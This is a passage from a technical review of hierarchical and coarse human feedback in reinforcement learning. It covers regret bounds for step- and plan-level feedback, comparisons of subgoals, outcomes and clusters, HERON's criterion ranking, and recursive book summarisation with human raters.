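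The size of the bonus comes from a guaranteed limit on the total regret of the algorithm that trains the low-level policies. Total regret is how far these policies fall short of the best policy over all attempts, counting both lost ratings and missed goals. The more misses the system has already seen, the less of this shortfall can be due to lost ratings, so the bonus shrinks by κ times the share of misses.

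In the second step, the system assumes that every argument will reach its goal. This is false early in training, but an estimate based on past essays would always be out of date, because the consequences of choosing an argument keep changing as the low-level policies improve. The system instead plans with the outcome expected once those policies are trained.

### Why the errors add up instead of multiplying

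The proof also works backwards through the essay. At each argument, the expected loss is at most the sum of the loss from writing it badly, the loss from missing its goal, and the loss passed back from the arguments that follow. The passed-back loss has a coefficient of exactly 1. If each argument instead multiplied it by 1.5, a loss passed back through nine arguments would grow 38-fold.

The penalty limits the loss from misses. A miss can spoil the rest of the essay, and the proof bounds this damage by the probability of a miss times 2 × H_h × H_l. Because the penalty κ is at least that large, the regret of the low-level policy already covers the damage. The total loss is therefore at most the sum of the regrets from the separate writing tasks, apart from logarithmic factors and a term for chance variation. Yan and Lipton present this result as settling a point that Leike and colleagues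 speculated about in their 2018 agenda.

Even when errors only add up, the total can be large. Suppose an essay can score up to 1,000 points, and each of its ten arguments loses 3 points in quality and misses its goal 0.1% of the time. The bound on the loss is then 10 × (3 + 0.001 × 2,000) = 50 points. With a 1% miss rate it is 230 points, because each miss counts as a loss of 2,000 points, twice the essay's maximum score.

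When a standard learning algorithm trains the low-level policies, the bound on the average loss after K essays falls in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many essays. The bound also grows with the number of distinct writing tasks. In a maze of identical rooms, what the system learns in one room applies to all of them, so splitting the task gives a better bound than learning it whole. But in an essay, making the same point after a different opening may be a different task, so the number of tasks could be huge.

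The method also doesn't reduce the total amount of feedback. People consider less of an essay at a time, but they still rate every step of every essay, so a 1,000-word essay needs 1,000 ratings if each word is a step.

One score per argument, rather than one per step, might be enough. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide an episode into m segments and give the learner one feedback signal for each. If that signal is a noisy sum of the segment's rewards, the number of segments hardly affects the regret.

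The result is very different when people can answer only yes or no, with "yes" more likely as the sum rises. The regret then contains the factor exp(H × r_max / 2m), where H is the number of steps and r_max is the largest reward per step. If H × r_max is 10, this factor is 148 for one segment (m = 1) and 1.6 for ten. A long segment can have such a high total that people would almost always say yes, so the answer reveals little about how high the total is. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) had earlier found the same contrast without using shared features to represent the reward. Neither analysis covers goals or pairwise comparisons, but both support the view that numerical feedback can be coarse without losing much.

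### Comparisons of steps do not rank the goals

Comparing steps, unlike rating them numerically, may not show how people rank the goals. Suppose an essay has room for one argument, A or B, and the system can write each with or without an example. The table gives two sets of values a reader might place on the results.

| Text | Reader 1 | Reader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Argument A, plain | 1 | 4 |
| Argument A, with an example | 2 | 5 |
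| Argument B, plain | 4 | 1 |
| Argument B, with an example | 5 | 2 |

Both readers think an example adds 1 point to either argument, so under the logistic choice model, each picks the version with the example 73% of the time. Because their answers follow the same pattern, the system cannot learn which reader it has from any number of these comparisons. If it chooses argument A and has Reader 1, it loses 3 points.

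A few numerical ratings would show which argument is better. So would comparisons between the best versions of A and B, in which either reader would choose the better argument 95% of the time.

Yan and Lipton prove more generally that for any deterministic learning algorithm that sees only comparisons within goals, there is a task on which its loss stays the same however many comparisons it collects. Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, as *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) also notes, so anything all versions of an argument share cancels out.

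### When comparisons of steps are enough

A shared reward function can fill the gap. Suppose the value of a passage is a weighted sum of its features, with the same weights for every argument. For example, the reader might give evidence a weight of 2 and clarity a weight of 1. If the versions of argument A differ in both features, the system can learn both weights from the reader's comparisons of those versions, then score passages that nobody has compared. If the best version of A has 3 units of evidence and 1 of clarity, it is worth 7. If the best version of B has 1 unit of evidence and 4 of clarity, it is worth 6, so A is the better choice.

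This fails if the arguments also differ in something that stays constant within each of them, such as relevance to the essay question. Suppose relevance has a weight of 3, and B has one unit of relevance while A has none. B is now worth 9 and is the better choice. But comparing versions of the same argument cannot reveal the weight of relevance, because all versions of an argument are equally relevant.

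Yan and Lipton recommend not asking about plans at all if step-level comparisons can produce every difference in features found between plans.

This condition doesn't match the impossibility proof, which allows comparisons only between two versions of the same argument. Yan and Lipton's comparison algorithm instead chooses its pairs from all goals together, so a person might have to compare a passage making argument A with one making argument B. Both passages are short enough to judge, and the answers would distinguish Reader 1 from Reader 2.

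Such comparisons could also rank longer plans, because in this model a plan's value is the sum of its arguments' values. Whether people must judge plans therefore depends on whether they can compare short passages that have different aims. This may be difficult when the passages come from different points in an essay, where they serve different purposes.

### The algorithm for comparisons

This second algorithm, Hier-REGIME, builds on an existing single-level method called REGIME. It works in two stages.

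In the first stage, the system looks for two low-level policies whose expected features differ most in the directions that earlier pairs covered least. For example, if all the earlier pairs differed in evidence, it might choose a pair that differs in clarity. It writes a passage with each policy and asks which is better. After N_l comparisons, it fits the reward weights to the answers and computes the best low-level policy for every goal.

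In the second stage, the system keeps these low-level policies fixed and chooses pairs of high-level policies in the same way. It asks for N_h comparisons of plans, fits the weights again and picks the best high-level policy. Yan and Lipton show that, if N_l is large enough, the system can compete with the best combination without searching through every pairing of plans and ways of writing them.

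The choice of pairs depends on their features but not on anyone's answers, so a designer could prepare all the step-level questions in advance and avoid the wait between queries. But unlike questions chosen by information gain, these questions do not adapt to the person's earlier answers.

The system also needs a simulator that accurately predicts each policy's features, and it has to search over pairs of policies, which can be very slow. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls designing tractable algorithms for active query selection an open challenge. For single-level comparisons, it proposes algorithms that use standard reinforcement learning as a subroutine.

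### Judging a plan that someone else will execute

A person comparing two outlines has to imagine the essays that would result. Yan and Lipton distinguish two kinds of feedback the system could ask for. Current feedback rates a plan as it is currently executed, while idealised feedback rates it as if it were executed perfectly. The two can conflict, as in this invented case.

| Plan | Value if executed perfectly | Value as currently executed |
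|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 9 | 5 |
| Simple | 7 | 6 |

With idealised feedback, the system would learn to prefer the ambitious plan, which currently produces the worse essay. Current feedback avoids this bias, but it requires people to know how well the low-level policies write. Yan and Lipton expect this to be a sizable mental burden because the policies improve over time, and they suggest that an AI assistant might supply the information. The burden is smaller in Hier-REGIME because the low-level policies finish training before anyone compares plans, so people only have to learn what one fixed set of policies can do.

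People don't need to make this effort when they give idealised feedback, and the feedback's bias shrinks as the low-level policies approach perfection. Yan and Lipton show that the resulting error in a plan's score is at most proportional to N_l^(-1/2).

### What the error rates mean

The table gives Yan and Lipton's bounds on the final loss, without constants.

| What people judge | Bound on the loss |
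|---|---|
| Steps only, where that is enough | N_l^(-1/2) |
| Steps, and plans as currently executed | N_l^(-1/2) + N_h^(-1/2) |
| Steps, and plans as if executed perfectly | N_l^(-1/4) + N_h^(-1/2) |

Halving the step-level term takes 4 times as many step-level comparisons with current feedback, where the term scales as N_l^(-1/2), and 16 times as many with idealised feedback, where it scales as N_l^(-1/4). If all the constants were 1, reducing the term to 0.1 would take 100 comparisons with current feedback and 10,000 with idealised feedback. The plan-level term is the same in both cases, and halving it takes 4 times as many comparisons of plans.

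These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that idealised feedback must be slower. The slower rate appears to come from a loose step in the proof. The error in the learned weights depends on the squared size of v + b, where v is the random noise in people's answers and b is the bias. Expanding the square gives v², b² and a cross term, 2vb. Yan and Lipton's estimate of the cross term produces the power of −1/4. But 2vb never exceeds v² + b², and using this bound instead gives N_l^(-1/2) + N_h^(-1/2), the same rate as for current feedback. Current feedback might still need fewer labels by some constant factor, but the contrast between 4 and 16 would disappear.

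The rates also omit constants that can be very large. In the proof for idealised feedback, the bound contains a multiplier that grows exponentially with the size of the reward weights, which include κ. For a toy essay with two arguments of five words each, κ is at least 20. If features can differ by as much as 1, the multiplier exceeds 10^17. The rates can therefore show how the bound changes as labels accumulate, but not how many labels to buy.

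### Can people imagine how a plan will turn out?

No study seems to have tested either algorithm directly with human raters. Working systems such as *MENTOR* (2024) use human feedback to guide agents that set their own goals, but their experiments address different questions. The closest evidence on current and idealised feedback comes from *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025). It studies whether people's preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) depend on how capable they believe the agent to be.

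In one user study, one group watched a video of a simulated car driving safely and another watched it drift across lanes and crash. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. With 46 people per group, those who had seen the crashes leaned more towards cautious driving than the other group (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video, and the analysis included only answers given with extremely high confidence.

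Still, the study suggests that people do not automatically assume perfect execution. Designers who want feedback based on that assumption would have to ask for it explicitly, and even then people might not be able to ignore what they have seen the agent do.

Dandekar and colleagues also simulated the effects on learning. An agent had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff, and it took a random action a fixed share of the time. Simulated raters judged its behaviour assuming that it was perfect, or that it made random moves at some other rate. The table shows the agent's average score after training.

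| Share of random actions | Raters assume a perfect agent | Raters assume the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

When raters assumed perfection, a clumsy agent did worse because it learned to walk close to the cliff and often fell off. At 10%, though, the agent did better when raters assumed perfection than when they assumed the truth, so idealised feedback is not always worse.

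These agents also could not improve beyond a fixed level, however much feedback they received. In Yan and Lipton's model, the bias of idealised feedback fades because the low-level policies eventually become nearly perfect. If a writing model can never carry out an ambitious plan well, more labels will not remove this bias.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should ideally judge by the best performance the agent can reach after training, which may differ from both its current performance and perfect performance. Since nobody knows that level in advance, they recommend showing raters a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour, and repeating this as training proceeds. This is a practical way to inform people about the low-level policies, a problem Yan and Lipton left open. However, the driving study tested the influence of one video, so it does not show whether regular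 updates improve the final agent.

People may also misjudge the plan itself. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out 43 research ideas that other experts had already rated as written proposals, spending about 100 hours on each. New reviewers then rated the finished projects. The average effectiveness score of ideas from a language model fell from 6.00 to 4.13 out of 10, while that of ideas from human experts barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.78. For most qualities, the ratings before and after were only weakly correlated.

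This shows that judgements of plans can systematically favour one kind of plan. It does not test idealised feedback, because nobody asked the first reviewers to assume perfect execution. Yan and Lipton's analysis allows for random errors and for the gap between current and perfect execution, but not for a rater who is wrong about what perfect execution would achieve.

Letting people edit plans has mixed effects as well. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) user study, people could revise plans that language-model agents had written for everyday tasks. Their involvement lowered plan quality overall, particularly when the original plan was already perfect, but it helped in a task where the plan contained an error.

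### Where the goals come from

Yan and Lipton assume that someone supplies the goal function, which limits how good the system can become. If the function proposes only stale arguments, the system will learn to write the best essay it can from them. Yan and Lipton point out that people often know good goals, since writers already work from outlines. They also show that a system with several candidate goal functions could treat them as options in a bandit problem and do nearly as well as the best one, though the result will only be good if at least one candidate is.

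Every goal must also be reachable, meaning that at least one low-level policy achieves it with certainty in the available number of steps. This rules out an argument that sometimes needs 150 words when the limit is 100. Hier-UCB-VI would still plan as if that argument always succeeded.

For comparisons, the size of κ depends on how much people care about reaching the goal, and Yan and Lipton assume that instructions can raise it as high as needed. A rule such as "always prefer the passage that makes its argument" might raise it enough where success is obvious. The rule would be harder to apply to an argument that comes across only partly, because the model does not allow for partial success.

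Defining a goal as a single state suits a maze, where the goal might be a particular door, better than an essay. In the essay, the state is the text so far, so strictly only one exact wording would reach the goal. The example makes more sense if the state records the essay's arguments but not their wording. But then the reward for a later passage cannot depend on earlier wording, so the system could not learn to avoid using the same phrase in every paragraph.

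If the state does keep the full text, judging becomes harder for raters, who may need to have read the first eight arguments to notice that the ninth contradicts the third. Yan and Lipton's limit applies to the length of the passage that people judge, not the length of the context they need to judge it. Their theorems apply most directly to tasks where a short summary of the earlier steps is enough, such as when a robot only needs to know which room it is in.

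## When can one coarse answer replace many detailed ones?

Yan and Lipton proved that comparisons of steps may leave the goals unranked. Several research groups have worked in the opposite direction, asking people about something coarse, such as the result of an attempt or an order of priorities, and letting a machine work out what the answer implies for the details. One answer can then label a lot of behaviour that nobody has looked at. This saves effort, but people may not notice when the machine gets the details wrong.

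| What the person judges | What fills in the details | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| The result of an attempt | A second reward model, defined on the robot's motions | The description of the result covers everything the person cares about |
| Which subgoal to pursue next | A low-level policy that learns to reach it | Any way of reaching the subgoal is acceptable |
| Which group of behaviours is better | A rule that copies the verdict to pairs of members | Members of a group are about equally good |
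| Which criteria matter most | A decision tree that compares pairs automatically | A clear lead on a higher criterion outweighs everything below it |

### Judging the result of an attempt

Specifying how a robot hand should pick up a cup takes many numbers, but a person watching mostly notices whether the cup slid, tilted or came up cleanly. In *Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2018), Pinsler, Akrour and colleagues designed a learning method that uses this difference. In their grasping task, ten numbers describe the motion, but only three describe the result: how far the object moved horizontally, how far vertically, and how much it turned.

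The system keeps two reward models. The outcome model learns from comparisons of results. The motion model predicts the reward of a motion for a given object before the robot tries it, and it learns from the scores that the outcome model assigns. Each attempt then goes as follows:

1. For each type of grasp and each promising place to hold the object, the motion model estimates the reward and its own uncertainty. The robot picks the combination with the highest estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty.
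2. A low-level policy for that type of grasp proposes the motion, and the robot carries it out.
3. The system reduces the attempt to its outcome numbers and calculates how much a comparison would be expected to change the outcome model. It asks for one only if this exceeds a threshold, λ.
4. The outcome model scores the attempt, whether or not anyone gave an answer, and the score goes into the motion model's training data.

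The fourth step produces most of the saving, because every attempt gets a score but only some lead to a question. The quantity in the third step is the information gain, used here to decide whether to ask at all rather than which of many pairs to ask about.

Pinsler and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm that throws a ball at a target from the left or right of the landscape. Six numbers describe the throw, and two describe the result: the distance from the target and the ball's initial speed, which stands in for the energy used. After 500 throws, the system chose the better side 97% of the time. A version that learned the motion model directly from comparisons, without an outcome model, did so 75% of the time.

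Pinsler and colleagues then varied the threshold over 200 throws. With λ at 0.3, the system asked about 60 questions and reached an average reward of about 2.05. With λ at 0.9, it asked about 10 and reached 1.85. With 10 questions, it learned which side to throw from faster, but its throws were less precise. They suspect that it converged early to a slightly wrong reward, which was good enough for choosing a side but not for aiming. So the right number of questions may depend on the level at which the system has to act. The paper doesn't compare these results with asking questions at random times, so it doesn't show how much the threshold itself contributed.

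In the simulated grasping task, the robot started with 12 demonstrations of each of three grasp types. Its success rate rose from 58% to 89% over 250 attempts, averaged over three runs. The paper doesn't report how many questions this took.

A program, not a person, answered these questions by comparing the outcomes under a hidden reward function, with random noise added. In the grasping task, that function counted the points of contact between hand and object, which the three outcome numbers don't include. The robot still learned to grasp well, presumably because a firm grip also tends to affect how the object moves.

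This will not always work. Suppose the robot lifts a cup twice with identical results, but on the second attempt the arm swings past someone's face. The three numbers are the same, so the outcome model must give both attempts the same score, and the motion model then learns that both motions are equally good. Having a person who saw the whole attempt rate the second one lower would not help much, because the system would treat conflicting ratings of identical outcomes as noise.

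A designer can fix this case by including the arm's smallest distance from a person in the description of the outcome, but only if they think of the danger beforehand. Each added number also makes the outcome model harder to learn, which reduces the advantage of asking about outcomes.

### Choosing the next subgoal

People can judge what an agent should try to do next instead of what it has done. In *Hierarchical learning from human preferences and curiosity*, Bougie and Ichise (2021) show a person an image of a situation and images of two subgoals, such as picking up a key and reaching a ladder in a video game. The person picks the better subgoal, calls the two equal, or says they can't compare them.

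A neural network learns from these answers to score subgoals. A high-level policy then chooses a subgoal, and a separate low-level policy tries to reach it. The low-level policy gets 1 point for success and loses 1 for failure. It also gets a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, because it might otherwise take a long time to reach its first subgoal. The system also uses curiosity to build the list of subgoals. It adds states that were surprising at first and became familiar after repeated visits, provided they look different enough from the subgoals already on the list.

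After each episode, the system estimates how uncertain the scoring network's scores are for the subgoals it pursued. It runs the network 500 times, switching off different random parts each time, and measures how much the scores vary. If a subgoal's scores vary a lot, the system asks the person to compare that subgoal with the one the high-level policy rated second.

Three friends and colleagues of the researchers gave the feedback, after an hour of practice on each task. They took 1.6 seconds per answer on average, while Christiano and colleagues' raters needed three to five seconds for clips. At that faster speed, the limit of 3,000 questions per Atari game would take 80 minutes to answer. On a simulated task of picking up and moving a box, the system needed only 156 questions on average.

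Bougie and Ichise found that asking about subgoals took about half as much feedback as methods that compare clips, although they claim a reduction of several orders of magnitude. Their agents also scored far higher, for example 19,914 on *Montezuma's Revenge* against 23 for comparisons of clips alone. The scores aren't directly comparable, because Christiano and colleagues hid the game score from their agents, while Bougie and Ichise's high-level policy learns from both the game score, with a weight of 0.7, and human preferences, with a weight of 0.3. The experiments therefore show that comparing subgoals can guide an agent that already has a reward, but not that it can replace that reward.

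The researchers also tried replacing their annotators, first with someone who knew only the controls of each game, and then with a neural network. The network used the agent's own experience to predict the average score that would follow from each subgoal.

| Game | Practised annotators | Non-expert | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 19,914 | 16,125 | 13,125 |
| *Private Eye* | 68,874 | 57,090 | 46,601 |
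| *Gravitar* | 3,100 | 3,081 | 2,947 |
| *Pitfall* | 1,288 | 1,022 | 611 |
| *Seaquest* | 17,143 | 16,062 | 14,286 |
| *Solaris* | 3,996 | 3,747 | 3,804 |

People helped most in games where rewards come late. If the agent has never used a key, a machine can hardly learn from the agent's experience that keys matter, but a person can guess it.

The non-expert did nearly as well as the practised annotators in several games. When labelling 500 situations in two ways, the non-expert disagreed with an expert on 3% to 11% of subgoal comparisons, depending on the game, and on 9% to 21% of individual actions. This suggests that subgoals are easier for beginners to judge. But part of the gap is to be expected, because a comparison has two main answers and a joystick has up to 18 positions.

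*PIPER* (Singh, Suttle and colleagues, 2024) also learns a reward for a high-level policy from comparisons, but it generates the answers from the environment's existing success signal instead of asking a person. It succeeded more than half the time on difficult simulated robot tasks, which is evidence that comparisons can train the upper level of an agent. Because no person answered the comparisons, the result is not evidence about human effort. The method also needs a ready-made success signal, which reward learning is supposed to do without.

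### What a choice of subgoal leaves open

The value of Bougie and Ichise's questions depends on the subgoals people can choose from. When the system drew its subgoals at random instead of finding them through curiosity, success on the pick-up task fell from 97% to 39%. Bougie and Ichise acknowledge that their system will not always find every useful subgoal, and they suggest letting the teacher propose a new one when none of the existing ones is right.

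A robot can also carry out a good subgoal badly. A household robot might correctly learn to fetch the plate before laying the table, then knock over a vase on the way. The person has compared two still images and may never see the route. The low-level policy still earns its reward for reaching the plate, and the curiosity bonus could even encourage the accident, since a broken vase is unfamiliar. In the previous method, a judge could at least watch the attempt and notice the problem, even if the system couldn't use that judgment.

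The system may also be wrong about whether it has reached a subgoal. In the Atari games, it counts a subgoal as reached when at least 20% of the pixels in a box around a landmark change. An enemy walking through the box might also change that many pixels.

Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018) dealt with part of this problem in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier method in which an expert corrects the agent instead of comparing options. In ordinary imitation learning of this kind, the expert supplies the right action for every step. Their approach, hierarchical guidance, has the expert start at the top:

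1. Check whether the whole attempt succeeded. If it did, label nothing.
2. If it failed, name the right subgoal at each point where the agent chose one.
3. Go through the attempt in order. Where the agent chose the right subgoal, check whether it got there.
4. At the first subgoal it missed, label the individual steps and stop. Stop too at the first wrong subgoal, since there is no use in correcting steps that lead to the wrong place.

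Suppose an attempt has 10 subgoals with 100 steps each. Labelling every step takes 1,000 labels. Hierarchical guidance takes fewer. If the agent chose its subgoals well but failed to reach the second, the labeller checks the whole attempt, labels the 10 subgoals, checks the first two stretches and labels the 100 steps in the second, which makes 113 judgements. If the first three stretches went well but the fourth subgoal was wrong, the labeller makes only 14 judgements, because no steps need labels.

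Labelling steps only in the stretches that fail a check saves time if checking a stretch is much quicker than labelling its steps, which is likely when success is visible at a glance. The coarse answer mainly shows where to collect detailed ones, rather than replacing them. But as before, if the expert checks only whether the agent arrived, a dangerous route passes, and no one labels the steps that made it dangerous.

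### Ranking piles of still images

In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, a person sees 2,000 states as dots on a map and can hover over a dot to see that state's image. The person draws loops around dots that seem equally good, then ranks the resulting clusters.

The map places states close together if they look alike or if the current reward model gives them similar scores, so it gets easier to use as the reward model improves. In the first round, the reward model has not learned anything yet, so the map can only place states by how they look.

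The system turns the ranking into ordinary comparisons by pairing each state in a higher group with each state in a lower one. If someone ranks 5 groups of 20 states, the 10 pairs of groups yield 400 comparisons each, or 4,000 in total. These comparisons are far from independent, because they all follow from one ranking. Five groups can be ranked in only 120 ways, so the ranking itself carries at most 6.9 bits, although the person also provides information by choosing what to put in each group.

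Cluster ranking matched the best result of single-state comparisons in less human time. On a simulated arm, it took 1,330 seconds instead of 3,345, a speed-up of about 2.5 times. On a simulated running robot that had to stand on its head, it took 1,800 seconds instead of 12,489, a speed-up of about 7 times.

Most of the data came from simulated people. The researchers timed a few rounds of real ranking to estimate how long each would take. A real person also taught two of the three tasks, with results similar to or better than the simulation's.

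The comparison method benefited from a simulated user that never made a mistake, but two other factors put it at a disadvantage. The researchers counted three seconds per comparison, a figure that comes from clips, though comparing two still images may take less time. The method also compared single frames, which Christiano and colleagues had already found takes many more answers than comparing clips. The speed-up over a good system based on clips could therefore be smaller.

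### Comparing groups of clips

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) extended the idea from images to videos in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their program arranges clips in a tree, with similar movements on neighbouring branches, and draws the tree as a ring. Clicking on a branch selects all the clips on it. The user places two groups side by side, removes any clip that doesn't belong, and says which group is better.

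Comparing two groups of clips can be more reliable than comparing two single clips, because mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose each clip in one group is 1 point better than each clip in the other, and a person misjudges each clip by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. With one clip on each side, they would pick the wrong side 24% of the time. If they judge eight clips on each side and average their impressions, the error rate falls to about 2%.

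But the system then has to apply the verdict to pairs of individual clips. Suppose the quality of clips within each group also has a standard deviation of 1 point. Even when the person is right about the groups, a clip drawn from the better group will be worse than one drawn from the other group 24% of the time. Averaging removed errors from the verdict, but applying the verdict to individual clips introduces errors into the labels. If quality within the groups varies half as much, the error rate falls to 8%.

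So the clips in a group must be alike in quality, not just in movement. A group of smooth lane changes may include one that forced another driver to brake, and that clip will look like the rest on measures such as steering and speed. If the person likes the group and misses that clip, the system learns that the manoeuvre was good. When Kompatscher and colleagues checked their clusters against the true rewards of simulated robots, clusters from the tree varied less in quality than clusters from two kinds of flat map, including the kind used for cluster ranking.

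For two groups of eight clips, the system turns each answer into 8 pairwise comparisons instead of all 64. When it used all 64, the agents often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

In the main simulation, a simulated user gave feedback on six tasks in one of three ways: comparing single pairs, choosing groups interactively, or accepting groups suggested by an active querying rule. The results from interactive groups were 69% better than those from single pairs, but interactive groups also provided more training data. Comparing single pairs produced 400 labelled pairs on average, while choosing groups interactively produced 690 and accepting suggested groups produced 1,209.

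The researchers then ran the test again with the same number of labelled pairs for each method:

| Who picks what to compare | Average normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Machine picks single pairs | 0.58 |
| Machine picks groups | 0.00 |
| User picks groups | 0.92 |

Groups picked by the machine did significantly worse than single pairs. This makes sense, since eight pairs from the same two groups provide much the same information. The advantage of groups is that they yield more labels for the same effort, and it disappears when the number of labels is held equal.

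Groups picked by the user still did better than single pairs, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.078). The simulated user also had an unrealistic advantage because it had access to the true reward of every clip and used this to choose comparisons spread evenly from the worst behaviour to the best. A real person would have to find those clips by exploring the ring.

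Ten people experienced in reinforcement learning tried both interfaces with a simulated hopping robot, for 21 minutes each. The group interface produced 87% more labelled pairs, but the system generated these pairs, so people didn't necessarily answer more questions. With groups, 10.8% of the labels were wrong, compared with 12.8% without them. The resulting robots scored 61% higher on average and did better in seven of the ten sessions, but the researchers claim no statistical significance because there were so few participants. Participants found the group interface more efficient and useful but harder to use, and one called it more cognitively demanding.

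The researchers recommend showing fewer than 200 clips per round. They also say the design may not scale to very large collections of behaviour, such as the outputs of a language model. People can see at a glance that several robots have fallen over, but to judge a group of eight essays they would have to read all of them.

### Ranking the criteria once

The coarsest question is which criteria matter most. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents HERON, a method in which a person answers this question once and the computer then labels every comparison automatically. HERON suits tasks where a computer can measure each criterion but nobody knows how much weight to give each one.

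For traffic lights, an engineer might rank the number of cars that get through as most important, followed by queue length and then waiting time. To compare two runs, HERON starts with the most important criterion. If the runs differ by more than a set margin, normally one standard deviation of that criterion across the collected runs, the better one wins. Otherwise, HERON treats them as tied and moves on to the next criterion. If the runs tie on every criterion, HERON discards the pair. It then trains a reward model on the winners and losers, as if a person had picked them.

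An order of importance is easier to give than a set of weights, and it doesn't depend on units. If rush hour doubles the length of every queue, queues have twice the influence on a weighted sum, but the order stays the same. In one test, Bukharin and colleagues changed the cars' speed limit halfway through training. HERON handled the change well, whereas training with a weighted sum either became unstable or needed a learning rate so low that it learned poorly.

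On a simulated grid of four junctions, agents trained with HERON did better than agents trained on weighted sums whose weights followed the same order of importance. They even did better than agents trained directly on the reward that the researchers used for scoring. The researchers suspect that a sum obscures a large change in one criterion, while the tree does not.

The results on programming were closer. HERON trained a small language model to write Python, ranking the share of tests passed above the type of error and the similarity to an expert's solution. With one attempt per problem, the model solved 1.72% of the test problems, compared with 1.71% for the best alternative. With 50 attempts, it solved 10.19%, compared with 9.81%. HERON also used an extra hand-tuned multiplier for programs that passed their tests, so the order of criteria alone did not produce these results.

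They also used HERON to train a chat model, ranking correctness above helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Automated judges preferred its answers to those of the starting model 65% of the time, compared with 57% for the better of two models trained with weighted sums. But the HERON model was trained with a different algorithm, so the gain may not come from the ranking. This experiment didn't reduce detailed labeling either, because annotators had already scored every response on all five criteria, and the ranking only replaced the decision about how to combine their scores.

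In none of these experiments did the researchers study how well people rank criteria. They set the orders themselves.

### When an order of importance is not enough

HERON needs a real order of importance. Bukharin and colleagues tested HERON on four simulated robots whose true reward is a weighted sum with no clear order. It matched training on the true reward for two robots and came fairly close for a third. On the fourth, a running robot called Cheetah, it reached only 0.62, compared with 0.94 for the true reward, though a hand-made weighted sum did no better.

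HERON's tree can't represent trade-offs. Suppose the margin for cars is 20. If one setting of the lights gets 21 more cars through but triples everyone's waiting time, HERON ranks it higher without comparing the waiting times. An engineer would probably prefer the other setting, even though they would sincerely say that throughput matters most.

The margins can also make the labels contradict one another. For example, three runs might be compared with a margin of 20 cars and a margin of 5 for the queue.

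| Run | Cars through | Average queue |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4 |
| B | 115 | 10 |
| C | 130 | 16 |

Runs A and B tie on the number of cars they get through, so A wins with its shorter queue. B beats C in the same way. But C gets 30 more cars through than A, so C beats A. No reward function can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. If each comparison appears equally often in the training data, the best fit gives all three runs the same reward, which loses the information in all three labels. How often such cycles occur depends on the data. Bukharin and colleagues found that margins anywhere from zero to two standard deviations worked well in their tests, so they don't seem to have hurt the results much there.

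Ranking safety first does not guarantee safe behaviour either. An engineer could rank the traffic simulator's count of emergency stops first, but if the count's standard deviation is 3, two runs that differ by two stops would tie, and the number of cars would decide between them. If the engineer set the margin for a tie to zero, a difference of one stop would be enough to decide, and the lights might learn to let hardly any cars through.

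## How are long texts and reasoning judged in parts?

Researchers split long language-model outputs, such as book summaries and mathematical solutions, into parts that are easier to judge. The table shows the main ways they do so.

| What gets judged | Who gives the labels | How researchers choose the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of passages, chapters and whole books | People | Mostly at random |
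| Errors in clauses, sentences and whole answers | People | One sampled answer per question |
| Steps in a mathematical solution | People at first, increasingly models | Often actively |
| Criteria on a checklist | Mostly models | Usually all of them, occasionally actively |

### Summaries built from summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise books averaging over 100,000 words, mostly fiction. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so the system works its way up a tree:

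1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens each, and the model summarises every passage.
2. The model joins 10 to 13 of these summaries together and summarises the result. This gives about 20 second-level summaries.
3. It goes on joining and summarising, up to eight summaries at a time, until one summary covers the whole book. This usually takes two more rounds.

At each level, the model also sees the summaries that come just before, so that it knows the story so far.

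Raters compared two summaries of the same input and picked the better one based on coverage, accuracy and coherence. Higher up the tree, they could also consider whether a summary captured larger themes. They judged each summary only against the text directly below it, which was the book itself at the bottom level and a set of shorter summaries at every other level. A rater could therefore judge a summary of a whole book without reading the book. This combines the hierarchical feedback and model assistance that Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018.

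A labeller needed over 12 hours to read a book and over an hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. But at the bottom level, reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes and comparing two summaries of it another 1.5, so one comparison for each of the 200 passages would take about 13 hours, as long as reading and summarising the whole book. Splitting the book therefore saves time only if labellers don't have to judge every part. A model trained on only the first second-level summary in each book and the passages beneath it did about as well on whole books as one trained on the full tree.

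Wu and colleagues started with the opening passages, added the first second-level summary once the results looked reasonable, and finally drew a level at random and then a task within that level. They did not choose parts by how informative they were. About 90% of the tasks in a typical tree are at the bottom, so drawing the level first greatly increases the share of questions about higher levels. With four equally likely levels, a quarter of the questions are about the summary of the whole book.

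To test the system, labellers read 40 popular new books and rated summaries of them. They gave over 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7 and over 15% a 5, but the average was well below that of summaries written by people. Summaries of whole books scored much lower than any of the separate tasks in the tree, because errors accumulate on the way up the tree. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model, given only that passage, summarised it as a marriage proposal. Raters one level higher would have no way to notice the mistake, and could even mark a summary as accurate for repeating it.

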